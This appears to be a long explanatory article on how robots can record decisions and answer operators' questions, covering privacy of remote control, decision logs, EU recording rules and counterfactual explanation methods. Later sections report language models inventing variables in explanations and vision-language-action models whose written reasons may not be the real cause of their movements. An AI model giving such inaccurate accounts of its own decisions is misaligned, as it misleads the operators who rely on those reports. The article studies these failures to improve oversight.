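1X describes this as a temporary stage that will supply the data for making NEO autonomous. Owners can end a session at any time and opt out of some data collection. The robot's ears light up blue while an employee is in control, but visitors and children who don't know what the light means may not realize that someone is watching. BGR also reports worries that someone could hack a household robot.

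The robot can avoid much of this exposure when it only needs information. It can ask a resident which drawer the spoons go in, since the resident knows the answer and already sees the kitchen. If it can't identify an object, it can send remote staff a cropped picture of it and no audio. Live video and remote control are necessary only when the robot can't carry out the movement. The resident should approve each of these sessions and choose which rooms it may cover.

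Motional's agents have no access to cameras or microphones inside the car, and May Mobility says it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to an agent after the session ends. Deleting a home robot's video protects the household's privacy, but it can remove the evidence of what the helper saw. The robot could keep the question, the answer and the one picture the answer relied on, encrypted and under the owner's control.

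A resident must also be able to decline remote help without losing control of the robot. If nobody in the house can answer and the owner has not allowed outside staff to look, a robot such as NEO should put down what it is holding and leave the chore unfinished.

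## What people ask a robot and what it must record

An operator who finds the wrong bolt in a product will want to question the robot about it. A truthful answer has to come from data the robot stored at the time, so the developer needs to know in advance what people are likely to ask.

### What people asked household robots

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The study used 22 scenarios, 15 of them videos. Each person watched four or five short videos of robots doing chores, such as folding laundry, and read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. After each video or report, participants wrote two questions about it and two broader ones about the robot's task and behaviour. They also rated from 1 to 5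 how important it was that a robot could answer each question.

The first author sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second person independently sorted 96 of them and agreed on 79%.

Questions about execution details, such as which ingredients the robot had put in a salad, were the largest category, at 21.4%. Questions about the robot's abilities made up 12.6%, and questions about how well the task had gone made up 10.7%. Why-questions, the main subject of research on explainable robots, made up only 9.8%. About 28% of these were contrastive questions, which name an alternative, as in "Why did you decide to pick an orange and not any other fruit?"

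How people learned about the robot's work affected what they asked. Questions about execution details made up 36% of the total after written reports but 16% after videos, which had already shown most of the details. An operator who returns to a finished batch is more like someone reading a report, so a factory robot will probably get many questions about simple facts.

### Why rare questions can matter most

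Questions about potential problems made up only 6.1% of the total but had the highest average importance, at 4.01 out of 5. They include "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" and questions about how the robot makes sure it does a task correctly. Questions about how the robot knew something averaged about 3.95. Why-questions had the second-lowest average, 3.58, just above questions about the robot's mental state, at 3.53.

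One explanation is that people ask what happened out of curiosity, whereas the answer to a what-if question can tell them whether it is safe to leave the robot alone. But the gap between potential problems and why-questions is less than half a point, and every category averaged above 3.5, so the ranking doesn't justify leaving why-questions out.

The scenarios may also have made why-questions seem less important than they are. The videos came from robot demonstrations, and only a few of the written reports included failures, such as a broken plate. *When, What, and How to Explain?*, a summary of related studies, lists robot errors, inabilities and uncertain decisions among the situations in which users want explanations. "Why?" may be the most important question for someone investigating an error such as a wrong bolt.

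### Novices, experienced users and professionals

Wachowiak and colleagues compared the 76 participants who rated their experience with robots from 1 to 3 out of 7 with the 24 who rated it higher. The novices asked more about execution details (23.3% of their questions compared with 15.7%) and the state of the surroundings (9.8% compared with 3.1%). The experienced group devoted a larger share of its questions to potential problems (4.6 percentage points more) and to how the robot made decisions (3.5 points more).

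Even in the experienced group, most people were not professionals, since only 4 of the 100 participants had ever programmed a robot. Participants watched each robot do a task only once, in clips that averaged 35 seconds, and had no stake in the result. People who work with the same robot every day may ask why it behaved differently that day rather than what it can do.

There is little evidence about professional users. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a study in which Gebellí and colleagues worked with nurses in a geriatric unit to design a robot that could explain itself, but nurses' needs may differ from those of factory operators. A site can partly fill this gap by having its technicians and inspectors spend a month writing down every question they have about the robot, including those nobody could answer.

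### The data each answer needs

The table applies the 12 categories to the bolt cell.

| Type of question | Share in the study | Example from the bolt cell | Data the answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | "Which bolt did you put in tray 1?" | The object, place and result of each action |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you handle M10 bolts too?" | A list of skills and limits, with success rates from tests |
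| Self-assessment | 10.7% | "Did you check the size?" | The result of each check, and the usual success rate |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why M6 and not M5?" | The options, their confidence values and the rule that chose between them |
| Surroundings | 8.1% | "How many M6 bolts are left?" | The state of each bin, and when the robot last saw it |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did you wait for an answer?" | Start and end times |
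| Source of knowledge | 6.4% | "How did you know that bin 2 held M6 bolts?" | The picture, message or stored note the robot relied on, with its date |
| Mental state | 6.2% | "What did you think I meant?" | The probability of each reading of the instruction |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | "What would you do if bin 2 were empty?" | A copy of the decision rule that can run on invented inputs, and test results |
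| Way of deciding | 5.4% | "When do you ask me for help?" | The thresholds and the costs behind them |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Which tray is next?" | The current plan |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "Who else can give you orders?" | Settings, permissions and software versions |

A log of past events isn't enough to answer questions about potential problems, because those problems may never have happened. The developer has to keep the decision rule in a form that can run on changed inputs. The developer also needs test results, because the arm may fail to carry out a response even when the rule selects the right one.

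To answer questions about its surroundings, a robot should store "no person detected" and "no reading" as different values. Otherwise, an empty field left by a switched-off sensor could be mistaken for an empty zone.

Participants asked robots some questions that they could not answer truthfully from any record, such as whether they had enjoyed a task. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a survey by the UK AI Security Institute in which 61% of people thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions. A robot can reply that it has no data about enjoyment and report how the task went.

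### A decision record for one bolt

Suppose an operator tells the arm, "Put a bolt in tray 1." The arm asks the shift leader which size to use, and the answer is "M6". Later that morning, an inspector finds that the product needed an M5 bolt. The decision record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:41:07 to 09:41:52 | Investigators can't match the decision with the job sheet or other machines' logs |
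| Observation | "Put a bolt in tray 1"; picture 48213; tray empty; M5, M6 and M8 in stock; light curtain clear | Nobody can tell whether the robot misread the scene |
| Options considered | M5, M6, M8, ask, refuse | An option that the robot rejected looks the same as one it never considered |
| Confidence values | M6 0.50, M5 0.30, M8 0.20; before calibration 0.58, 0.27, 0.15 | The developer can't check calibration or recompute the decision |
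| Thresholds and costs | Wrong bolt 5, question 1, so act above 0.80 | An auditor may judge the decision by a threshold that the site set later |
| Action taken | Asked at 09:41:08; placed M6 at 09:41:52 | The plan may look like proof of what the arm did |
| Person consulted | Shift leader, code 17, who saw picture 48213 and five possible answers | Nobody can judge whether this person had the information to answer |
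| Answer received | "M6" at 09:41:40 | The robot's own guess looks like the cause |
| Software version | Planner 4.2, prompt 19, calibration map 7, gate 3.1 | The developer can't repeat the decision or find others that the same fault affected |

The inspector can see from this record that the gate worked. The arm's confidence in M6 was below the threshold, so it asked the shift leader, who gave the wrong size. The site should next check the job sheet, which may have been out of date.

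If the record omitted who answered and what they said, it would show that the arm placed an M6 bolt at a confidence of 0.50 despite a threshold of 0.80. A developer would probably look for a fault in the gate, and the next shift leader would read the same job sheet and give the same wrong answer.

The record should also include the inspector's finding, as a later entry that refers to the original one, because the developer needs outcomes to check whether the robot's confidence is well calibrated.

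The software should write the record at the moment of the decision, from the same variables that the gate used. A description written afterwards by a language model may contain invented reasons. The robot also needs to record pauses, refusals and questions, because operators will ask why it did not act. For the movement, it can store the failure detector's scores and alarm limits as a series linked to the record.

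### Finding the right record

Operators rarely use the same words as the software, so the robot needs a way to match each question to the right record. *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, describes a robot that attaches its logs, such as navigation messages and pictures of what its vision system focused on, to individual steps of the plan. A language model then picks the steps that a question refers to and combines their logs into an answer.

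The researchers tested this on 180 questions about six plans. They scored each method by F1, which is high only if the method finds most of the relevant steps and few irrelevant ones. The language model scored 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.62 for a method that compares the meaning of texts and needs less computation, and 0.02 for matching by keywords and grammar. In a preliminary study with 30 people, users seemed to prefer the combined answers to raw logs.

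The F1 score measures whether the software finds the right steps. Neither it nor users' preferences measure whether the final answer is correct. A developer should therefore show the original entries next to the answer, so that the operator can check each sentence against the entry it was built from, such as "M6, 0.50".

### Storage and privacy

Text records take little space. If 12 arms each make 60 decisions an hour for 16 hours a day, they produce 11,520 records a day. At 2 kilobytes each, the records take up about 7 gigabytes over 300 working days. Adding one 200-kilobyte picture to each record brings the total to about 700 gigabytes, and continuous video from every arm at 2 megabits per second would take about 52 terabytes.

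Keeping video only from the seconds around an alarm, a stop or a question saves space but discards the evidence of failures that the robot did not detect, like the wrong bolt it placed with high confidence. It is better to keep all video until the products have passed inspection, and after that to keep a random sample as well as the clips around alarms. Text records are worth keeping for much longer, because a bolt may work loose only after several years.

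The records also contain information about people. Pictures may show a technician, and the answers reveal how often each shift leader makes mistakes. The record can use a code instead of a name, with the list that matches codes to names stored elsewhere under stricter access. Blurring faces protects the technician's identity, but the body's outline should stay visible if the picture has to show whether someone was within reach.

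The site should also decide in advance whether managers may use the records to judge workers. A shift leader who expects a reprimand for every wrong answer may start choosing "can't tell" whenever the picture is slightly unclear, and the line will stop more often.

### Protecting the record from changes

After an accident, the manufacturer, the site and the operator may each have a reason to alter the record. One common protection uses hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. The method works as follows:

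1. The robot computes the hash of each finished record.
2. It includes that hash in the next record, so each record depends on all the earlier ones.
3. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the site, such as an insurer.

If someone later changes 0.50 to 0.85, the record's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. A person who controls the computer could recompute every later hash, but the result would differ from the code the insurer holds. Pictures can stay in separate files, with only their hashes in the chain, so the site can delete a picture for privacy without breaking the chain.

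Hashes don't show that a record was correct when the robot wrote it. If the camera's clock was wrong or the software saved the wrong confidence value, the chain preserves the error. Records made after the insurer received the last hash have less protection, so the robot should send a new hash immediately after any collision.

### What EU law requires robots to record

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines, including most factory robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. It requires machines to support two kinds of record:

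- A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload.
- For machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and some autonomy, data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, for one year.

In the bolt cell, the second rule could cover software that decides whether a person is in the zone, but not the choice between M5 and M6. The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a VLA that stops learning before delivery.

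Both records serve only to show national authorities, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. The rules give operators no right to see them. The rules are also unclear on whether a site may use the same data to answer its operators' questions, so keeping a separate decision record is safer.

Another provision requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration, legitimate or not. A machine must also be able to identify its safety software at any time. These requirements support the version field in the decision record and help reveal tampering.

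Article 12 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*) requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems. It lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, says logs from high-risk systems must be kept for at least six months.

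Article 13 requires instructions that let an organisation use the system properly. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Articles 12 to 14 of the EU's AI Act will not apply directly to robots that count as machinery, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply. The European Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, points out that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

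| Robot or system | Main recording rules | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with the AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in a medical device, such as some movement aids | AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI used in employment, for example to rate workers | AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Driverless car | Separate vehicle rules | Set by those rules |

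The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines built for military or police use and research machines in temporary laboratory use. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them, and this exclusion may apply to some home robots. The AI Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before its application dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

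EU data protection law applies to personal data in the records of all these robots. A legal duty to keep safety data for a year therefore doesn't permit a site to keep every picture of its workers indefinitely.

### Who has a duty to answer

Keeping a record does not oblige anyone to answer questions from it. The Machinery Regulation's ergonomics section comes closer to such a duty. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must tell operators in a comprehensible way about its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why". But an arm could announce "I am putting an M6 bolt in tray 1 because the shift leader chose it" and still have no way to answer a question about the same bolt an hour later.

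Article 86 of the AI Act creates a right to an explanation, which the organisation using the system must provide. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right belongs to a person affected by a decision that the organisation based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

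The article applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, except critical infrastructure. A worker who lost a job because an AI system gave low ratings to their answers to robots might be able to use it, but an operator who wants to know why the arm chose M6 could not.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the right applies, and the 2026 amendments left that date alone. But they postponed the rules that class these uses as high-risk to 2 December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before then.

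A voluntary standard, IEEE 7001-2021, deals more directly with questions to the robot. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that data recorders in driverless cars had shown investigators what went wrong but not why. According to OECD's *IEEE 7001-2021*, the standard applies to all autonomous systems, from care robots to chatbots. It grades their transparency in levels, and the published draft set out these levels for users, above a level 0 for no transparency:

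| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the system works, with example scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive training material, such as a simulation |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity, on request |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system would do in a given situation, on request |
| 5 | Continuous explanations adapted to the user's needs and situation |

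Level 3 covers "Why did you just do that?" and level 4 covers "What would you do if...?", the kind of question that participants in the household study considered most important. But the draft's wording limits level 3 to the most recent activity. A robot could meet it by explaining its last movement and still be unable to answer questions about a bolt it placed that morning.

A buyer who needs a robot to answer questions about its decisions should specify in the purchase contract which fields the robot records, how long it keeps them, who may see them, and which questions it must be able to answer. The buyer can test this before accepting the robot by letting it work for a day, changing one of its thresholds at noon, and then asking about decisions from the morning. If the robot gives the afternoon's threshold for those decisions, it is not answering from its records.

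## Answering why and why-not questions from the robot's decision rules

A decision record can show that the arm asked a question instead of placing a bolt, but to explain why, the software has to rerun the decision with something changed and check whether the response changes. This works for robots with a decision procedure that a program can inspect and rerun, such as a gate with a loss matrix, a planner or a behaviour tree.

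### The unstated alternative

People who ask a contrastive question often leave out the alternative. An operator who asks an arm "Why did you stop?" could have any of these alternatives in mind:

| Stop instead of... | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| carrying on | The failure detector's score crossed its limit |
| slowing down | The site requires a full stop after that alarm |
| putting the bolt down first | The surface below was not free |

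All three answers can be true of the same stop, but an operator who wanted one of them learns little from the other two. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that he did it because that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner probably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

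Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three planning problems and collected 168 questions. About 90% were contrastive, and the most common kind asked why the plan included a certain step at all. Why-questions were much rarer in the household study by Wachowiak and colleagues. The difference probably arose because Krarup's participants were familiar with the planning problem and had the plan in front of them.

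The simplest remedy is for the software to ask which alternative the operator means. It can offer the options listed in the decision record.

### An answer from the gate

In the second bolt example, the probabilities were 0.87 for clear, 0.07 for ambiguous, 0.02 for infeasible and 0.04 for unsafe, and the robot asked.

To tell the operator why the robot didn't act, the software can hold the probabilities of "ambiguous" and "infeasible" fixed and move probability between "clear" and "unsafe". If u is the probability of "unsafe", the expected loss is 0.41 + 20u for acting and 0.93 + u for asking. Acting has the lower expected loss when 19u < 0.52, so the robot would have acted if the probability of "unsafe" had been below about 0.027.

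The software can also keep the probabilities fixed and change the costs. The robot would have acted if the cost of an unsafe action had been below 14 instead of 20.

An operator who expected a refusal needs different numbers:

| Question | Change in the evidence | Change in the costs |
|---|---|---|
| Why ask instead of act? | Chance of danger below 0.027 instead of 0.04 | Cost of an unsafe action below 14 instead of 20 |
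| Why ask instead of refuse? | Chance of danger above 0.58 instead of 0.04 | Cost of refusing a clear instruction below 0.87 instead of 4 |

Who should resolve a dispute depends on which column it concerns. If the operator knows that the shape by the trays is a jacket, the dispute is about evidence, and a technician can move the jacket or improve the sensor. If the operator accepts the 0.04 but finds the question overcautious, the dispute is about priorities. The people who agreed on the costs then have to decide whether to change them, because a lower cost for unsafe actions would also affect every later decision.

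The robot would also have acted if the chance of ambiguity had been below 0.03 instead of 0.07, with the difference added to the chance of "clear", or if the cost of a needless question had been above about 1.28 instead of 1. Software often reports the smallest change, but 0.013 of probability and 6 units of cost have no common scale. It is better to give one change in the evidence and one in the costs, and to list the rest on request.

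Before computing counterfactual answers, the software should rerun the gate on the recorded values, using the costs and software version from the day of the decision. If the rerun doesn't produce "ask", the record is incomplete or the version is wrong, and the counterfactual answers can't be trusted.

### Replanning with the operator's alternative

A planner chooses among a huge number of possible sequences, so its choice seldom comes down to one threshold. Krarup and colleagues have the planner work out the alternative in full:

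1. The operator asks, for example, "Why did you fill tray 2 before tray 1?"
2. The software turns this into a constraint, that tray 1 comes first.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning problem, and the same planner solves the new version.
4. Another program checks that the new plan is valid for the original problem.
5. The operator sees the two plans side by side, with their costs and with every added, removed or rescheduled step highlighted.

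If the original plan takes 42 seconds and the new one takes 51 because of an extra gripper change, the operator knows why the robot chose the original. The operator can then add a second constraint to the first and continue.

If the new plan takes only 38 seconds, the operator has found a better plan, and the planner chose the original order because it missed the alternative. In tests on standard planning problems, many constraints led to better plans on the harder problems, even though a program had generated the questions behind them largely at random. One constraint shortened a plan from about 256 time units to 171. Replanning compares the results of two choices according to the planner's model. It doesn't show how the planner's search arrived at the first choice, and software that always answers "because the alternative is worse" will sometimes be wrong.

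The median extra time to find a first plan after a question was under 4 seconds on every problem, although times for individual questions ranged from 245 seconds shorter than the original to 117 seconds longer. For 86 of 840 questions, the planner found no plan within its limit of three or six minutes. Questions that ruled out a step failed most often, in 30 of 120 cases. When the planner finds no plan in time, the software can report only that it found no alternative within the limit, not that none exists.

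*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the same loop to problems that mix separate steps with continuously changing quantities, such as battery charge. It provides a web interface where the user selects a question and compares the plans.

### When goals conflict

Sometimes the operator's alternative is impossible because the robot can't meet all its goals. Suppose the arm has 10 minutes before a pickup. Filling tray 1 takes 6 minutes, filling tray 2 takes 5, and a camera check takes 2. Filling tray 1 and filling tray 2 form a minimal conflict, which is a set of goals that can't all be met, but dropping any one makes the rest achievable. The camera check isn't part of the conflict because the arm has time to do it and fill either tray.

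From this, the software can answer "Why isn't tray 2 in the plan?" (it conflicts with tray 1) and "How could you fill it?" (by leaving out tray 1). In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) combine such calculations with a language model. The model translates the user's question into a formal one, a planning tool computes the conflicts, and the model puts the result into words.

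The researchers checked 100 of the users' questions and found that the model had correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91. In most of the errors, the model either asked for clarification unnecessarily or tried to answer without the planning tool. Answering without the tool is more dangerous because the reply may sound the same as a computed one. The study did not measure whether the final wording matched the computed conflicts.

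Letting people word their own questions also did little to improve their scores on the task. Among 131 people planning a family's afternoon, those with the language model scored an average of 20.8 points out of 27, compared with 20.5 for those who chose from fixed questions and got template answers. Users of the language model picked 62% of their questions from its suggestions. A short list of relevant questions may therefore work just as well for an operator who rarely questions the robot.

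### Searching a behaviour tree for causes

Many robots run on a behaviour tree, a diagram of checks and actions that the software repeatedly works through from left to right. A sequence node moves on to its next child only if the previous one succeeded, while a fallback node moves on only if the previous one failed. In the bolt cell, a sequence might be "zone clear?", "grip firm?" and "place bolt", so if the grip check fails, the arm does not go on to place the bolt.

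The tree itself shows which check failed, but the cause may lie further back, for example in an action that changed the grip a minute earlier. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, describe a way to find such causes:

1. While the robot works, the software records each change in its state and the result of every node.
2. It builds a causal model, a network of variables with rules for how each depends on others. The tree supplies some of the links. The developer adds which variables each node reads and changes, and how the variables affect one another.
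3. The operator's question becomes a pair, such as "ended the task" and "repeated the exercise".
4. The software restores the recorded state at that moment, changes one earlier variable at a time, and recomputes everything that depends on it.
5. It keeps each change that would have led to the operator's alternative. If no single change does, it tries two at once, and so on.

In the paper's example, a robot leads a memory exercise and ends it after the user makes a mistake. If a caregiver asks, "Why didn't you repeat the sequence?", the software answers that the user's frustration level was 0.8 and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. The caregiver can then ask why the level was 0.8, and the software searches the earlier passes through the tree for the reason.

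To test the method, the researchers changed one variable at the start of a simulated run, found the first point where the robot behaved differently, and asked about that difference. The answer counted as correct if it included the changed variable. The method succeeded in all 687 cases with randomly generated trees, taking at most 0.37 seconds. In the memory exercise, with 33 nodes and 26 state variables, it succeeded in all 196 cases and took 0.52 seconds on average.

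The perfect score mainly confirms that the program works as intended, because the search tries every change at a given depth and the causal model matched the simulator's own rules. The correct variable could also appear anywhere in the list of explanations, which averaged about 10 entries in the memory exercise and had as many as 37. An operator would need the software to pick out a few, and the paper leaves that step to future work.

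On a real robot, if the model is missing a link, the answers can leave out a cause without warning. For example, if the developer forgets to include how oil on the bolts affects the grip, no answer will mention oil. The method also assumes that the same state always leads to the same result, which isn't true of a gripper that slips one time in fifty.

### Shorter answers from goals and preferences

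Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that choose among plans using stored facts ("beliefs") and goals ("desires"). When asked "Why did you do that?", such a program can list the goals, facts and preferences that led to the action, but the list gets long. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens the list for questions like "Why did you do X instead of Y?" by keeping only the reasons relevant to the choice between X and Y.

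In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee and can get it from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- Its goal was kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, the colleague with the coffee machine, was not in her office.
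- It ranked kitchen coffee above shop coffee.
- It ranked using its own card above borrowing one.

If the question is "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", only the second and last parts remain. The others explain why the agent went to the kitchen, which it would have done with either card. The software finds the point in the tree of goals where the two options separate, and drops the goals and choices above it. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the operator would have asked about any that were surprising.

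Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees to measure how much shorter contrastive answers are than full ones. Once the full answer had more than about 10 parts, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing.

If the operator names no alternative, the software considers every action the agent could have taken instead and includes any part of the explanation that would appear in the answer for at least one of them. This makes the answer longer but less likely to leave out what the operator wanted. Guessing a single alternative can be worse than giving a longer answer if the guess is wrong. For example, one test answer explained why a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it omitted the fact that the first side was done. That answer would not help someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. Such omissions may be one reason people in Winikoff's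 user study did not always prefer the shorter answers.

### Finding the component that can answer

An operator who asks "Why is tray 1 empty?" doesn't know whether the gate, the planner or the gripper was responsible. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, built a system that sends each question to the part of the robot that can answer it. They tested it on TIAGo, a wheeled robot, in a studio apartment. Five components each had their own explainer:

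| Component | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the instruction, the plan and the status of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads the filtered navigation logs |
| Asking people for help | A causal model searches for changes that would have led to success |
| Speech | A fixed template reports that a sentence ran over its time limit |
| Pizza recommender | A program ranks the ingredients by their influence on the choice |

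A selector first checks whether the plan was invalid or a step failed. If so, it chooses the explainer for that component. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

The researchers staged 20 situations, such as a blocked path or a person who refused to help, with three versions of the instruction and three of the question. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the logs, and with a version of HEXAR that ran all five explainers and used a language model to combine their answers.

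| | HEXAR | One model reads all logs | All explainers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| True cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

The combined version, which ran every explainer, found the cause nearly as often as HEXAR but added many errors. In one case, the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. Both versions identified this cause, but the combined version also falsely reported that the plan had been wrong. An operator who believed this might change a working plan.

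The selector chose the wrong explainer once in 180 questions. The planner had left out a trip to the living room, and someone asked why the robot didn't go there. The selector sent the question to the navigation explainer, which replied that it didn't have enough information. This is a good way to fail because the operator knows to ask again or look in the logs.

The test suited HEXAR in one respect, because each staged situation belonged to one component and this selector always picks exactly one. If a worn gripper and a bad plan had both contributed to an empty tray, it could have reported only one of them. Three of the researchers judged the answers without seeing which system had produced them, and they rarely disagreed.

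### Language models that answer from logs

A language model is useful for understanding freely worded questions and for summarising many entries, such as all the questions the arm asked that morning. In the HEXAR test, the single model that read all the logs was competitive on planning and navigation, where the problem often appears in the relevant messages. It did much worse on cases where the robot asked people for help, which involves several linked steps.

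The behaviour-tree study found the same weakness. The researchers gave two language models the tree, the rules and the full record of the memory exercise. The answers included the changed variable in 6% to 53% of cases and took 2.3 to 23.8 seconds on average, depending on the model and prompt. With one prompt, the smaller model, phi4, named nonexistent variables in 188 of 190 answers. When the models did identify a real cause, they gave its recorded value correctly only 21% to 58% of the time. Both are small models from 2024 and early 2025, and each had to do everything in one step, so current models would probably do better. An operator still can't tell a correct answer from an invented one by its style.

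If the language model has to cite a record field for each claim, a program can catch many of these errors by checking that the field exists and that its value matches the claim. Claims containing "because" or "would have" need a further check, since a value can be in the record without having affected the decision. For those claims, the program should also require a result from rerunning the gate, the planner or the causal model.

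The table applies this check to a draft answer about the second bolt example.

| Claim in the draft | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The chance of danger was 0.04." | The recorded value is 0.04 | Keep |
| "I would have acted below 0.027." | A rerun of the gate gives 0.027 | Keep |
| "A technician was standing by tray 1." | The sensor entry reads "unidentified shape" | Remove |
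| "I asked because tray 1 often gets the wrong bolt." | The gate doesn't use past errors | Remove |

If too little of the draft remains after the check, the software should show the original entries instead. The check can't detect omissions. An answer could pass with every number correct but not mention that the camera was dirty, so the operator needs to be able to open the whole record.

### "What would you do if...?"

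How much an answer about an invented case is worth depends on how much of the robot the software has to run again.

| Question | What to run | What the answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| "What would you do if the chance of danger were 0.10?" | The gate | The exact response, which is to ask |
| "What would you do if someone stood by tray 2?" | The whole chain from sensor data to gate, several times on edited inputs | How often the robot would choose each response, if the edited inputs resemble real ones |
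| "Would the bolt fall if you moved faster?" | A physics simulation, then tests on the arm | A range of likely results |

The first answer assumes that the extra probability comes from "clear". The second requires the invented scene to be consistent. If the developer empties the M6 bin in the picture but leaves 40 bolts in the stock list, the robot's response to that contradiction is weak evidence of what it would do with an empty bin.

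Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, distinguish "What if I do this?" from "What if I had acted differently?" They note that a robot may need a simulator to explore what might have happened. The second question is harder to answer because the simulation has to match one particular occasion, including facts nobody recorded.

Suppose a bolt slipped at full speed, and the operator asks whether it would have held at half speed. The record contains the grip force and the path, but not how oily the bolt was, so a developer can run the simulation at full speed with 200 friction values and keep the runs in which the bolt slips, say 60. The developer then repeats those 60 at half speed. If the bolt holds in 45, the robot can report that it held in 45 of the 60 simulations that matched the accident, but not that the real bolt would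 have held.

If none of the 200 runs reproduces the slip, the simulator is missing something, and its results at half speed can't be relied on. A developer should also compare the simulator with the real arm's ordinary runs. If the real arm drops 2% of its bolts and the simulated one drops none, the simulator is unlikely to predict faster movements well. Where an error could hurt someone, developers have to settle such questions by testing the real arm.

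Learned controllers are harder to question in this way. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement-learning agents only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. A developer can edit a camera image and rerun a VLA to see whether the robot's movement changes, but the network has no written rule that the developer could use to calculate when it would change.

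## Checking whether a learned robot's stated reasons are the real ones

Some VLAs write a few sentences about the scene and their next step before each movement. This text looks like the written rule that a neural network otherwise lacks, but nothing forces the network to follow it. Suppose the arm in the bolt cell writes, "A box on tray 2 is in the way, so go around it," and takes the long way to tray 1. That sentence could have any of these properties:

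| Property | Meaning for the detour | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The arm does better when it writes reasons | Compare success with and without the text |
| Consistent | The picture shows a box on tray 2, and the arm goes around it | Compare the text with the picture and the movement |
| Faithful | The arm went around because of the box | Take the box away, rerun the network and see whether the arm goes straight |

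A robot arm might say it took the long route because there was a box in tray 2. That explanation can be helpful and consistent without being faithful to the real cause. If nearly every demonstration in the training data used the long route, the arm might take it with or without the box. In that case, a technician who believed the explanation would clear tray 2, and the arm would keep taking the long route.

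In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish "functional" reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning. Their definition of faithful is stricter than the one in the table because it requires the movement to result from the text. If someone changes a driving model's written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right. Someone who wants to correct a robot by editing its text needs this stricter kind of faithfulness, but an operator who wants to know why the arm made a detour only needs the box to have been the real cause.

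### Better trajectories without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues began with Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from NVIDIA that write reasons and then plan a trajectory. They compared two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. For 200 driving samples, an annotator looked at the camera image and judged whether the two versions gave different reasons and whether each version's reasons fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's trajectory came closer to the expert driver's.

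The later version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the annotator preferred its reasons, but it also improved where both versions' reasons were equally poor and where the annotator preferred the earlier version's. When the two versions gave similar reasons, accuracy along the road improved about as often when those reasons fitted the scene as when they didn't. The earlier version did better only where the reasons had changed and neither version's reasons fitted the scene.

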